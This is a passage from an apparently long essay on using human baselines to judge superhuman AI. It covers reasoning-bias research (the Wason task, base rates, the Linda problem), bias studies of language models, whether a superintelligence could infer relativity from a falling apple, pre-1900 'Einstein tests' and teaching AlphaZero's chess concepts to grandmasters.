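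The small samples did not matter much, because so many other researchers have run the task. Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, combined 228 experiments. Among people who made one of the four most common choices, 19% were right with abstract rules and 29% with everyday ones. With rules about what people may do, such as a minimum age for drinking beer, 64% were right. All three figures are somewhat too high, since they leave out anyone who made a less common choice. The drinking version is also a different task, because solvers look for people who might be breaking the rule and don't have to test whether the rule is true.

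Ragni and colleagues counted at least 15 theories of the task and called that number embarrassing for their field. The result is very reliable, but researchers still dispute its cause. This matters for comparisons with machines, because if people fail by misreading the question, their failure is weak evidence about how well they reason.

### A positive test

Base-rate neglect is the tendency to overlook how common something is. The standard example concerns breast cancer screening. Suppose 1% of the women screened have cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer?

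Bayes' theorem gives the answer. The chance of having cancer and testing positive has to be divided by the total chance of testing positive:

P(cancer | positive) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078, or 7.8%.

*How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) cites a report by David Eddy that 95 out of 100 physicians estimated the chance of cancer given a positive test at between 70% and 80%. They had apparently confused it with the chance of a positive test given cancer, which is 80%.

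The calculation is much easier with whole numbers of people. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of them test positive. Of the 990 healthy women, about 95 also test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, which is again 7.8%. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage call such numbers natural frequencies. They argue that people learn about the world by counting cases and that percentages are a recent invention, so a test that uses percentages may miss an ability people have.

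They gave 60 students in Salzburg 15 such problems in different formats. An answer counted as correct only if the number was right and the student's notes showed a valid method. Students answered 16% of the problems correctly when the information was in percentages and 46% when it was in natural frequencies. In a shorter version, which gave the total number of positive tests directly, the figures were 28% and 50%. None of the students knew Bayes' theorem beforehand. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) also report that physicians reached the right answer in 46% of cases when the problems used natural frequencies.

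The improvement has held up, but the typical success rate is lower. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis in which 4% of people succeeded with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. It also found that many people who went wrong had turned the natural frequencies back into percentages, perhaps because school had taught them to. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009) found the improvement again among 342 students, though mainly among those who were good with numbers.

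### The same problems with a pencil

These errors are weak evidence that a machine could surpass people. Anyone who knows the formula and has a pencil will get 7.8%, as a computer does, and a more intelligent machine can't improve on that because it is the correct answer. In the Linda problem, 15% of the undergraduates were right without help, so a perfect machine could only tie them. In the terms used earlier for games, these problems have no headroom above the best humans.

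The argument's human baseline is therefore an untrained person who answers by intuition. That baseline is sometimes the right one. A patient who has just opened a letter from the clinic probably won't do the calculation. A program that did it would help, as would a leaflet saying that 8 out of every 103 women with a positive result have cancer.

Even simple tools can help. *Interactivity Fosters Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* reports that people reasoned better about Bayesian problems when they could move cards representing the information around on a table, whether the problems used percentages or frequencies.

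People often don't recognize that they need to calculate. *On the study of statistical intuitions* (1982) describes how most psychologists test their results with formal statistics but decide by intuition how many people to study, even though they have formal tools for that too. A machine that always noticed when to calculate would have an advantage even over trained people. Testing this would require mixing problems where the need to calculate isn't obvious into ordinary work, and letting experts use any tools they like.

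### Whether the standard is right

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen rejected the argument at an earlier step. In *Can human irrationality be experimentally demonstrated?* (1981), he argued that no experiment could show ordinary people to be incapable of sound reasoning. In his view, the only evidence that can justify a rule of reasoning is what people find convincing when they think carefully. A theory of human competence, as opposed to performance on a given day, rests on the same intuitions, so it can't conflict with the correct rules. When people seem to fail, they have made a slip, they lack some education, or the experimenter has applied the wrong rule.

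One of Cohen's examples shows what he meant by a wrong rule. A patient has either disease A or disease B, and A is 19 times as common. A test that is right 80% of the time for either disease indicates B. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of A is still 19/23, or about 83%. Cohen thought the patient should take the treatment for B anyway, because the patient wants to know about this one case, not the long run.

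This advice is hard to accept once the probabilities are converted into numbers of patients. Among 2,000 such patients, 1,900 have A and 100 have B. The test indicates B for 380 of those with A and 80 of those with B. If all 460 took the treatment for B, it would be wrong for 380 of them. Cohen has a point only if the patient has reason to think that the base rate doesn't apply, for example because A is common in a region where the patient has never been. That would justify using a different base rate, but not ignoring base rates in general.

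His worry about wrong rules is more convincing for the selection task. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in 1994 that people approach the task by looking for the most informative evidence. Suppose you want to know whether prawns always give you a headache. In a year, you eat prawns on 10 days and have a headache on 20. If you pick a day without a headache and check whether you ate prawns, you will almost certainly learn nothing, because the chance of finding prawns is zero if the rule is true and only about 3% if headaches have nothing to do with prawns. If you pick a day with a headache, the chance is 50% if the rule is true and about 3% if there is no connection.

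Looking at headache days corresponds to the standard mistake of turning over the 3. It is a good strategy when both things are rare and there are many cases. Wason and Shapiro had already suspected that people treat the four cards as a sample from a larger set, although the instructions mention only the four. Taken literally, the task still has one correct answer, but people who get it wrong may be using a method that works well outside the laboratory.

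Keith Stanovich and Richard West studied differences between people for evidence on the dispute. *Individual differences in reasoning* (2000) reports that someone who makes one of these errors is more likely to make others, which random slips would not explain. On many tasks, including Linda and the selection task, students with higher scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, gave the textbook answer more often. That would be odd if psychologists had chosen the wrong standard.

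This is reasonable evidence but not proof, since the SAT may reward the same school-taught habits as the textbook answers. The pattern also failed on some problems, including certain versions of the base-rate problem, where abler students were no more likely to give the Bayesian answer. Stanovich and West took these exceptions as a sign that the standard for those problems might be open to question.

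### Errors as savings

A more recent theory accepts the idealised reasoner as a description of the best answer but not as a fair standard for a brain that has limited time and energy. Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths set it out in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020). On their account a good way of thinking is one that maximises

expected value of the result − expected cost of the time and computation spent on it.

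One example is anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay too close to the number a person started from. Suppose a person's first guess is 16 units off, and each further step of thought halves the error. The person loses 1 point for each unit of error left at the end and 3 points for each step. The first step removes 8 units and the second removes 4, so both are worth taking. A third would remove only 2, so it would lose more points than it saved. The person stops 4 units from the truth, always on the side of the first guess. An observer would record a systematic bias, even though no other stopping point would have given the person a better score.

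Now suppose each step subtracts 0.1 points, as it might for a machine with ample computation. The best policy is then to take seven steps, which leaves an error of 0.125. Resource rationality thus gives some support to the argument for superhuman machines, because it predicts that a reasoner with more computation would make smaller errors, even if it were no wiser about how to use it. It also predicts that people will do better when they have more time or when more depends on the answer.

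Critics object that almost any behaviour looks optimal if theorists can decide how much effort thinking takes after seeing the behaviour. This is a serious problem unless researchers measure that effort separately or use their estimates to predict something new. The theory also fits some errors better than others. Checking whether all feminist bank tellers are bank tellers takes hardly any effort. Yet when Tversky and Kahneman showed 58 students the argument from inclusion alongside the argument from resemblance, 65% found resemblance more convincing. Saving effort is a poor explanation for that preference, since the students had both arguments in front of them.

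### Inflated pictures of human thought

Comparisons go wrong in the other direction when critics hold a machine to the idealised standard and forget that people fall short of it too. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for this habit in a 2013 paper on animal minds, *Morgan's Canon, meet Hume's Dictum*. The word combines anthropocentrism with confabulation, which means unknowingly making up a flattering account. People define an ability by an exaggerated idea of how humans exercise it, then conclude that the animal lacks it.

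Buckner's main example was the debate over whether chimpanzees understand what others see and know. Sceptics argued that the chimpanzees might only be responding to cues such as gaze direction. But humans rely on such cues too, and seldom construct a theory of another person's mind to notice where she is looking. Buckner later extended the point to artificial neural networks in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, arguing that some of the faults critics find in them have counterparts in human thought.

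A language model that chose D and 3 in the selection task would only be making the same mistake as many of Wason's students. If the model failed the Manchester version just as badly as the abstract one, that would be better evidence that it can't reason.

People who argue from human biases can make the opposite mistake and underestimate human reasoning. Researchers chose the problems used to study these biases because people get them wrong. A list of such errors is therefore weak evidence of how often people reason badly in an ordinary week, just as a book of optical illusions is weak evidence of how often they misjudge where a chair is.

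As with the Tower of Hanoi, human failures don't excuse a machine's failures when the question is whether to rely on it. Software that tells patients what a positive result means should match the formula, even if most people can't. Scale is another good reason to demand more of a machine than people achieve. A doctor who misreads test results misleads her own patients, but a program with the same fault could mislead all its users in the same way at once. It is also fair to hold a machine to the idealised standard if its makers claim it meets it.

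### Whether language models share the biases

A program that applies Bayes' theorem makes none of the errors described above, but a language model can, because it learns from text written by people who make those errors. Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave classic problems to OpenAI's GPT-3 in an early study, *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2023). They reported that it matched or beat people on many of the problems but made some typically human mistakes, including the conjunction fallacy. Small changes to the wording could also make it answer badly.

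Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found in 2022 that models, like Wason and Shapiro's students, did better on logic problems when the content was realistic. Their experiments included the selection task. A model that had simply learned the rules of logic should have done equally well with any content.

In 2023 Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski reported how OpenAI's models answered questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, what does the ball cost? Many people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 by itself. The right answer is 5 cents. As the models grew, they gave the tempting answer more and more often, but ChatGPT, which came later, mostly answered correctly. It often wrote out its working, which the researchers compared to a person using a notepad, but it did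 well even when they prevented this.

Success on famous problems is hard to interpret, because Linda and the bat and ball appear in many textbooks and web pages that the models trained on. In *A Peek into Token Bias* (2024), Bowen Jiang and colleagues changed details that don't affect the logic, such as Linda's name. The models' performance changed, which suggests that they partly relied on recognising the problem. A person who has read about Linda has the same unfair advantage, so researchers comparing people with models need problems that are new to both.

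Research published in 2025 suggests that some of the biases weakened in more advanced models while others grew stronger. In *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar*, Yang Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 18 biases that matter in business. The models gave the typical human response in almost half of the experiments. GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on problems with a clear mathematical solution, but it showed stronger biases on questions of preference, such as how much risk to take. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Pietro Bini, Lin William Cong and colleagues found a similar pattern across several families of models. Larger and more advanced models often gave the rational answer to questions about what to believe, but their answers about preferences became more human-like.

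This division weakens the argument that machines will be superhuman because they lack our biases. The models improved most on problems that a person can solve with a formula and a pencil. They improved least, or got worse, on problems that no formula settles, where a person without tools is at less of a disadvantage. It is also less clear that people's answers to those problems are biased, since disliking risk is not a mistake in the way that the conjunction fallacy is.

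In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared several language models with representative samples of Americans. In moral dilemmas, the models showed a stronger bias towards doing nothing than people did. Most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, unlike the human participants.

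These biases seem to have different sources. Cheung and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training had probably produced the biases they found. Itay Itzhak and colleagues studied a different set of biases in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025). They swapped the later training data between models with different initial training, and found that each model's biases mostly followed its initial training. If both results hold, removing one bias may not reduce another.

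The models in these studies are much weaker than those of late 2026, so the reported error rates are out of date. The studies still show that a language model can become more accurate at probability without becoming consistent in its advice. For example, one of Cheung's models might have answered "no" both when asked whether to report a colleague and when asked whether to keep quiet about him.

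## Judging whether an insight would be obvious to a higher intelligence

Some arguments about superintelligence depend on what a mind far beyond ours would find easy. Nobody can measure this, although psychologists can measure how much people remember and how often they break the rules of probability. People who make these arguments claim that a sufficiently intelligent machine would have seen almost at once what took humans centuries to discover. The best-known example is the claim that such a machine could work out general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, from a video of a falling apple.

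How quickly a reasoner sees an idea depends on its data, its prior knowledge, the computation it can do and the way it searches. In 1874 the economist William Stanley Jevons asked his readers for the two numbers that multiply to give 8,616,460,799, and doubted that anyone but himself would ever know them. They are 89,681 and 96,079, which anyone can check with one multiplication. Finding them by testing each prime in turn requires more than 8,000 divisions, which would take weeks by hand but almost no time on a computer.

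A better method makes the problem manageable even by hand. The product of two odd numbers is always a difference of two squares, so we can look for a square that exceeds Jevons's number by another square. The first candidate is 92,825, the smallest whole number whose square is large enough, and the 56th attempt succeeds:

92,880² − 8,616,460,799 = 3,199².

The factors are then 92,880 − 3,199 and 92,880 + 3,199.

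Jevons's readers all had the same number to factor. One who knew about differences of squares needed 56 steps instead of thousands, and one with a computer would have needed no cleverness. The factors would certainly be obvious to a higher intelligence, but a cheap laptop can find them too. Calling an insight "obvious", like calling a machine "superhuman", is therefore incomplete without saying what knowledge and tools the reasoner has.

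### Evidence, search and hindsight

An idea can be correct and still lack support from the available evidence. Copernicus proposed in 1543 that the Earth goes round the Sun. If it does, the nearer stars should appear to shift during the year, but nobody could see a shift. Friedrich Bessel measured one in 1838, at about a third of an arcsecond (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The naked eye can't resolve much less than 60 arcseconds. A more intelligent astronomer in 1543 might have guessed that the stars were too far away for the shift to be visible, but she could not have seen it. So anyone who calls an insight obvious should first say which observations favoured it over its rivals at the time.

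Other ideas, like Jevons's factors, are hard to find but easy to check. When people accept such an idea as soon as they hear it, that isn't evidence that they, or a machine, would have found it quickly.

Knowing the answer also distorts our judgement of how easy it was to find. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Readers who didn't know the outcome put the chance of a British victory at about 34% on average. Those he told that the British had won put it at about 57%. He told other groups that one of the other three outcomes had happened, and each group rated the outcome it had heard about as more likely. When he asked people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, they still couldn't set it aside.

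This is hindsight bias, and it affects experts too. The biologist Thomas Huxley, who knew as much about animals as almost anyone alive, said that when he first understood natural selection, he thought how stupid he had been not to think of it himself.

Counting independent discoveries is a better guide to how obvious an idea is than asking how easy it looks now. Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus on population growth, so the idea was within reach of people with the right background knowledge. But many naturalists had access to the same books, and only a handful made the connection. Researchers can test a machine in a similar way by giving it the relevant background knowledge in many separate trials and counting how often it finds the idea without a hint.

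### Three frames of a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of superintelligence, uses the short story *That Alien Message* (2008) to argue that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. In the story, the average IQ on Earth is 140, and the stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit of data a second. Scientists spend decades studying a few grids of about four million bits each. They work out that the grids show objects in a five-dimensional space, and then most of the physics that governs those objects.

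He then imagines a "Bayesian superintelligence", one that updates its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, watching the world through a webcam. He writes that by the third frame of a falling apple, it would have invented general relativity as a hypothesis. It might well favor Newtonian mechanics, but relativity would be "still a hypothesis under direct consideration".

Three frames reveal less about the apple's motion than one might think. A typical webcam takes 30 frames a second. An apple released at the first frame has fallen about 5 millimetres by the second and 22 by the third. If each pixel covers a millimetre, the camera can easily detect that the apple is speeding up. But the formula for constant acceleration,

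distance fallen = offset + (initial speed × time) + ½ × acceleration × time²,

has three unknown numbers, so three positions fit it exactly whatever the apple is really doing. Unless blur in the pictures supplies extra measurements, the third frame is the first that can reveal any acceleration, and it takes a fourth to test whether the acceleration is constant.

The difference between Newton's theory and Einstein's is vastly harder to see. For an object that falls a height h, the relativistic correction is a fraction of about gh/c², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and c is the speed of light. Over one metre,

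gh/c² = (9.8 × 1) / (3 × 10⁸)² ≈ 10⁻¹⁶.

A ten-thousandth of a trillionth of a metre is much less than the width of a proton. To detect it, the webcam would need pixels about ten trillion times finer.

Bayes' theorem shows what follows for a perfect reasoner:

odds after the video = odds before × (chance of these frames under relativity / chance under Newton).

Newton's and Einstein's theories predict the same frames, so the last factor is 1 and the superintelligence's odds between them are the same as before it saw the apple fall.

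### A physicist's objections

A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 with *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* The reply argues that the frames would not lead even to Newton's law of gravity, which holds that all masses attract one another.

Suppose that the camera sees two apples of 0.1 kilograms each, half a metre apart. The force between them is

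6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

If no other force acted on them, each would move about 1.3 billionths of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about a tenth of this because of an arithmetic slip, which doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times as hard as this attraction. Measuring the attraction between objects in a laboratory takes a deliberate experiment. Henry Cavendish's, in the 1790s, needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and an enclosure that kept out draughts.

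The video would show the apples falling side by side with no sign of attracting each other, which looks like evidence against Newton. To explain the fall, a Newtonian has to assume an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than an apple. The video also can't show how gravity weakens with distance, because the Earth's pull changes by only about three parts in ten million over a metre of height. Simpler explanations also fit, such as the ground exerting a constant force on everything, or the camera being on a spaceship that is accelerating upwards.

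The spaceship example supports Yudkowsky's argument more than titotal intends. Einstein's route to general relativity began with the idea that someone in a closed box can't tell gravity from steady acceleration. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, stress that he started from principles like this one rather than from data, worked out a theory that satisfied them, and only then looked for confirmation. A superintelligence that saw two apples of different masses fall at the same rate would have the same clue. The clue was still a long way from the theory, since Einstein had the idea in 1907 and didn't find the equations until 1915.

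Physicists accepted general relativity because of observations that no video of an apple contains. As Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) explains, Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory allows, and relativity gave that number with nothing adjusted to fit. The extra turning is so slow that it would take about three million years to complete a full circle. Relativity also predicted that starlight passing the Sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, twice the Newtonian estimate, and astronomers confirmed this during the 1919 eclipse.

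titotal shows readers pictures of an apple and some grass, invites them to deduce relativity from the pictures, and later reveals that both are computer graphics. The software that made the pictures contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so a machine that confidently inferred relativity from them would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

Part of the dispute is about what Yudkowsky meant. titotal reasons that merely writing down the equations of relativity is no achievement, since a monkey with a typewriter could do it, and so takes Yudkowsky to mean that the superintelligence would give relativity a fairly high probability. The objections succeed against that claim. Yudkowsky's wording makes a weaker claim, and whether it holds depends on how long the superintelligence's list of theories is and how it ranks them.

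### Weighing theories by length

For the ranking, Yudkowsky appeals to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data. A program L bits long starts with a weight of

2^(−L),

so each extra bit halves the weight. The method then discards every program whose output conflicts with what it observes.

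If relativity takes 100 more bits to write down than Newton's theory, its weight starts at about 10⁻³⁰ of Newton's, and the ratio stays there because the frames can't distinguish the two theories. If the difference is only 10 bits, the ratio is about 1 in 1,000, and a reasoner that tracks many thousands of theories might well include relativity among them. If relativity is the shorter theory, it has more weight than Newton's from the start.

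titotal thinks that Newton's theory is clearly simpler, because it takes fewer symbols and is easier to compute. Defenders of the claim reply that ease of computation is beside the point, since the method counts the length of a program and not how long it runs. They add that Einstein's central equation fits on one line. It does so only for someone who already has the mathematics of curved space, which takes many more lines to define. A superintelligence that had explored geometry for its own sake could reuse those definitions cheaply. Yudkowsky makes a similar point when he notes that Riemann invented his geometries before Einstein had a use for them. This moves much of the discovery into the machine's prior knowledge.

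Counting bits supports Yudkowsky only if enough of the bits are relevant. Three uncompressed webcam frames of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits a pixel, contain about 22 million bits. One defender guesses that the basic laws of physics would fit in a kilobyte, or about 8,000 bits. Yudkowsky himself says that one new bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, so picking out a theory of 8,000 bits takes at least about 8,000 bits of relevant data. But most of the bits in the apple video describe things like the pattern on the apple's skin, and titotal points out that a camera with its lens cap on in a dark room produces just as many pixels.

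A law of gravity can't produce a picture by itself. A program that outputs the frames also has to specify the apple, the light, the planet, and a camera with its lens and file format, and this part is probably far longer than the laws. Suppose the laws take 1,000 bits and the rest takes 5 million. A program with no physics in it, which moves a red patch down the screen faster and faster, would be shorter overall if it saved even 0.1% on the rest, because that is 5,000 bits. The shortest program might well contain no physics.

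Programs for Newton's and Einstein's theories need much the same code to describe the apple and camera, so including it moves both theories down the list without changing their order.

Solomonoff induction also requires infinite computing power, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. Even a version limited to 100-bit programs would be impractical, because there are about 10³⁰ of them and a machine that tried a billion billion a second would need some 40,000 years. A real superintelligence would have to find good theories without trying every program, and the formula doesn't specify how. Relativity may therefore be very hard to find among 10³⁰ candidates even if it is easy to recognise among a few.

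This leaves a fairly modest version of Yudkowsky's claim. A machine that already knew a great deal of geometry and kept a very long list of possible laws could have relativity on the list by the third webcam frame, but it could also have listed relativity before seeing any frames. The scientists in his story likewise bring all of human mathematics to the message, and they have ten years to think about each grid. The story is also fiction, so Yudkowsky could make sure there was a simple pattern to find.

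### Machines that have never read the answer

The scientists in the story take one good precaution against hindsight. They show bright students only the first 32 of a grid's 256 rows and check whether the students' theories predict the rest. Several researchers now want to do something similar with the history of science by training a machine only on what people knew before a discovery.

According to the transcript in IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed in February 2026 to train an AI system on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He called this a true test of AGI and thought systems able to pass it were still a few years away.

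The 1911 cutoff makes the task much easier than Yudkowsky's. By then Einstein had published special relativity and his idea about gravity and acceleration, and mathematicians had worked out the tools for curved space, so the machine would have much of Einstein's progress in its training data. The human baseline is still very high, because at most a few people managed the last step. NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports that Elon Musk objected to the test for this reason, saying that it describes superintelligence and not AGI. That seems a fair criticism if AGI means matching an ordinary person, since a system could fail the test and still equal almost every physicist who has ever lived.

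David Benrimoh and colleagues set out a fuller procedure, the Einstein Test, in May 2026. A committee secretly chooses a historical breakthrough and assembles the knowledge that preceded it. The system learns only from this material. The testers then describe the problems that scientists of the time faced, without emphasising the facts that later proved crucial. The system may ask for experimental results, and a team supplies any that scientists could have obtained then. To pass, the system must produce a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

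Letting the system ask for experiments makes this a more realistic test of discovery than three frames of video. Testers could also use the record to judge separately whether the system asked for the right measurements and whether it explained them. But the testers' description reveals that the problem has a solution within reach, which no scientist of the time knew. Pass or fail is also a crude result. If a system finds special relativity in one run out of a thousand, the idea is possible for it but hardly obvious, so testers should report the number of attempts and the hints given.

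Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried a small version of this. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on an article in Nature, describes how Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900, hoping it would come up with quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. His prompts described observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal in a way that wave theory can't explain. For general relativity, he gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift.

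The model mostly failed. It wrote plausible physics for the period but didn't connect the observations, and it often just imitated its sources. Its best-known answer, that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses, resembles Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in packets of energy.

Hindsight may make that answer look better than it is. A reader who knows about photons will take "independent pulses" to mean photons, but Newton had already suggested that light consists of particles, and nineteenth-century books discuss his theory. A fairer test would be to mix answers from prompts that mention the photoelectric effect with answers from prompts that don't, and check whether physicists can tell them apart.

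The failures are weak evidence that the ideas were out of reach for a more capable machine with the same books, because Hla's model is small. It has 3.29 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and can take in 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, at a time, according to his *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*. One version learned from 22 billion tokens of old text, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion in 2024, nearly 700 times as much.

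Any success would be hard to interpret too. According to the same page, the standard training set of 22 billion tokens includes some material from after 1900, so Hla also built a stricter version. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version that he also rewarded for explaining why nineteenth-century physics fails to account for the photoelectric effect, radioactive decay and the glow of hot objects. That version scored 0.58 on his physics evaluation, which is hard to judge without a human score for comparison, such as that of a physics student with the same books. Hla also chose the three puzzles knowing that they had led to new physics, whereas a physicist in 1900 had to pick them out from many other oddities, most of which led nowhere.

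Leaks affect larger projects as well. Nick Levine and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on text from before 1931, and Willison, a programmer and blogger, quotes them expressing interest in Hassabis's question. Zhang reports that the model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, because old documents have wrong dates or get mixed up during scanning. A single modern introduction to an old physics book could reveal the answer.

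In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues avoid the problem of dating documents by using ordinary models and removing the technical vocabulary from famous discoveries, so that each becomes an abstract puzzle. This takes fewer resources, but the discoveries are still in the models' training data, so the models may recognise them even without the vocabulary. Shalyt and colleagues suggest inventing worlds with hidden laws. Because the worlds are new, no existing document can reveal their laws, and the graders can decide in advance what counts as finding them.

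Zhang describes an experiment of this kind in which Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist and computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues gave a model data from many simulated planetary systems, all of which obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits, but when the researchers looked for the law behind its predictions, they found a different wrong law for each system. The model had far more relevant data than three frames of an apple, but it was built for prediction, and a system that searched for a single simple law might have done better.

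In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Zahavy, of Google DeepMind, gives a reason to expect such failures. He divides reasoning into deduction (working out what follows from premises), induction (generalising from many examples) and abduction (proposing a new explanation). He argues that Einstein must have used abduction, because he had too few observations for induction and nobody can deduce a theory's starting assumptions. In Zahavy's view, a language model could plausibly derive the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but is "structurally incapable" of making the jump to them.

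The argument shows that discovery needs something besides deduction and induction. Whether language models can supply it is an empirical question, and mathematics already provides some evidence that they can. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had stood for 80 years. Zhang quotes Mullainathan as calling this real conceptual progress, although the model combined ideas already in the literature. Shalyt and colleagues think that a large enough search easily produces new ideas, and that the scarce skill is judging which of them deserve years of work. If so, a machine might produce the equivalent of general relativity early in its search and discard it along with many other ideas.

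### Whether people could follow

People might be able to understand an insight once somebody showed it to them, even if they would never have found it themselves. If so, a superintelligence could teach us what it discovered, though philosophers disagree about whether it always could.

Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that humans may never be able to understand some truths. He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can't produce an understanding of that theory. A monkey can't grasp what an electron is, and McGinn sees no reason why humans should have evolved without similar limits. His main example is how the brain produces consciousness. We observe experiences only through introspection and brain cells only by studying the brain, and he thinks neither method can give us the concept that would link them.

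The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he calls people "universal explainers". A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Deutsch holds that the human ability to create explanations is universal in a similar way, so another mind could differ from ours only in speed and memory, and we can extend both with tools. On this view the monkey is a poor analogy, because monkeys lack this universal ability.

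Deutsch's argument has a gap because a person can run a program without understanding it. A clerk with a rule book could carry out every step of a chess program by hand without learning why any move was good. At one step a second, a trillion steps would also take the clerk about 32,000 years. Universality, like Hassabis's claim that the brain can learn anything computable, concerns what a person could do with unlimited time, but someone trying to understand a machine's theory has one lifetime and a small working memory.

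Another weakness, this one in McGinn's position, is that nobody can produce a clear example of something humans can never understand. Once we can state a theory well enough to say that we don't understand it, we have understood part of it. People have also failed to understand many things for centuries before somebody explained them, so a long failure is poor evidence of a permanent limit.

A recent case in mathematics favours Deutsch. Shalyt and colleagues report that Anthropic's model Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about when a map made of polynomials can be reversed. The construction was opaque at first. Mathematicians later worked backwards from it, explained it geometrically and generalised it. But we are more likely to hear about results that people have explained than about any that still baffle them.

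Lisa Schut and colleagues published a direct test of this question in 2025. They used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. What it learned is stored as numbers in a neural network, so the researchers looked for patterns in those numbers that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero chose from those it rejected. They treated each pattern as a possible concept.

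Most such patterns would be useless for teaching people, so the researchers kept a concept only if it passed two tests. First, a second network had to choose better moves in new positions of the same kind after training on positions that illustrated the concept. Second, the concept had to be more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

Four grandmasters, all among the world's strongest players, then tried to find the best move in a set of positions, studied similar positions along with AlphaZero's moves, and tried a new set. All four improved. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 positions before studying and 24 of 52 after. One went from 0 of 12 to 5, while another went only from 6 of 16 to 7.

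That is a substantial gain from a short lesson that offered little explanation beyond AlphaZero's moves. But with only four players and no comparison group, we can't tell how much of it came from the concepts rather than from practising on unusual positions. The players may also have learned what kind of move AlphaZero tends to play without grasping why it works, as Go professionals may have done with their openings. Testing the players months later, both on positions where the new idea should be used and on positions where it shouldn't, would help to separate understanding from imitation.

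The result is still evidence against the view that people can't learn any of a superhuman program's extra knowledge. It can't show that they could learn all of it, because the researchers had already discarded every concept that the second network failed to learn. The pupils were also exceptional players, and a club player might have learned nothing from the same lesson. To look for something like McGinn's closure in chess, researchers could pick the discarded concepts that clearly help AlphaZero win and test whether grandmasters still couldn't use them after months of coaching.

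## Using human baselines in forecasts

People also use human baselines to forecast how soon and how fast machines will overtake us. Some infer the speed from the human range, the distance between weak and outstanding human performance on a task. If the range is narrow, a machine that has just caught up with the weakest people should soon pass the strongest. Others ask when machines will outperform some group of people, and the answer depends on which group they name.

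### The village idiot and Einstein

In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known case that human intelligence spans a narrow range. He wrote that we usually picture intelligence as a line from the "village idiot" to Einstein, because we deal only with minds in that range. He drew a longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the low end, and the last two close together.

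Yudkowsky put the two men close together on his scale of intelligence because their brains have the same parts. Any genetic differences between them would be minor, like adjustments to an engine, whereas a chimpanzee's brain differs far more from both of theirs. He argued separately that the scale has room to the right of humans. Evolution shaped our brains for hunting and for arguing over food, and people need all their concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. If an important insight takes five minutes, someone awake for 16 hours a day could in theory have 5,760 a month, assuming that nothing slow, such as an experiment, has to happen between insights. Yudkowsky admitted that his picture of the far right came from science fiction, which isn't evidence.

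Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein belonged far over on the right.

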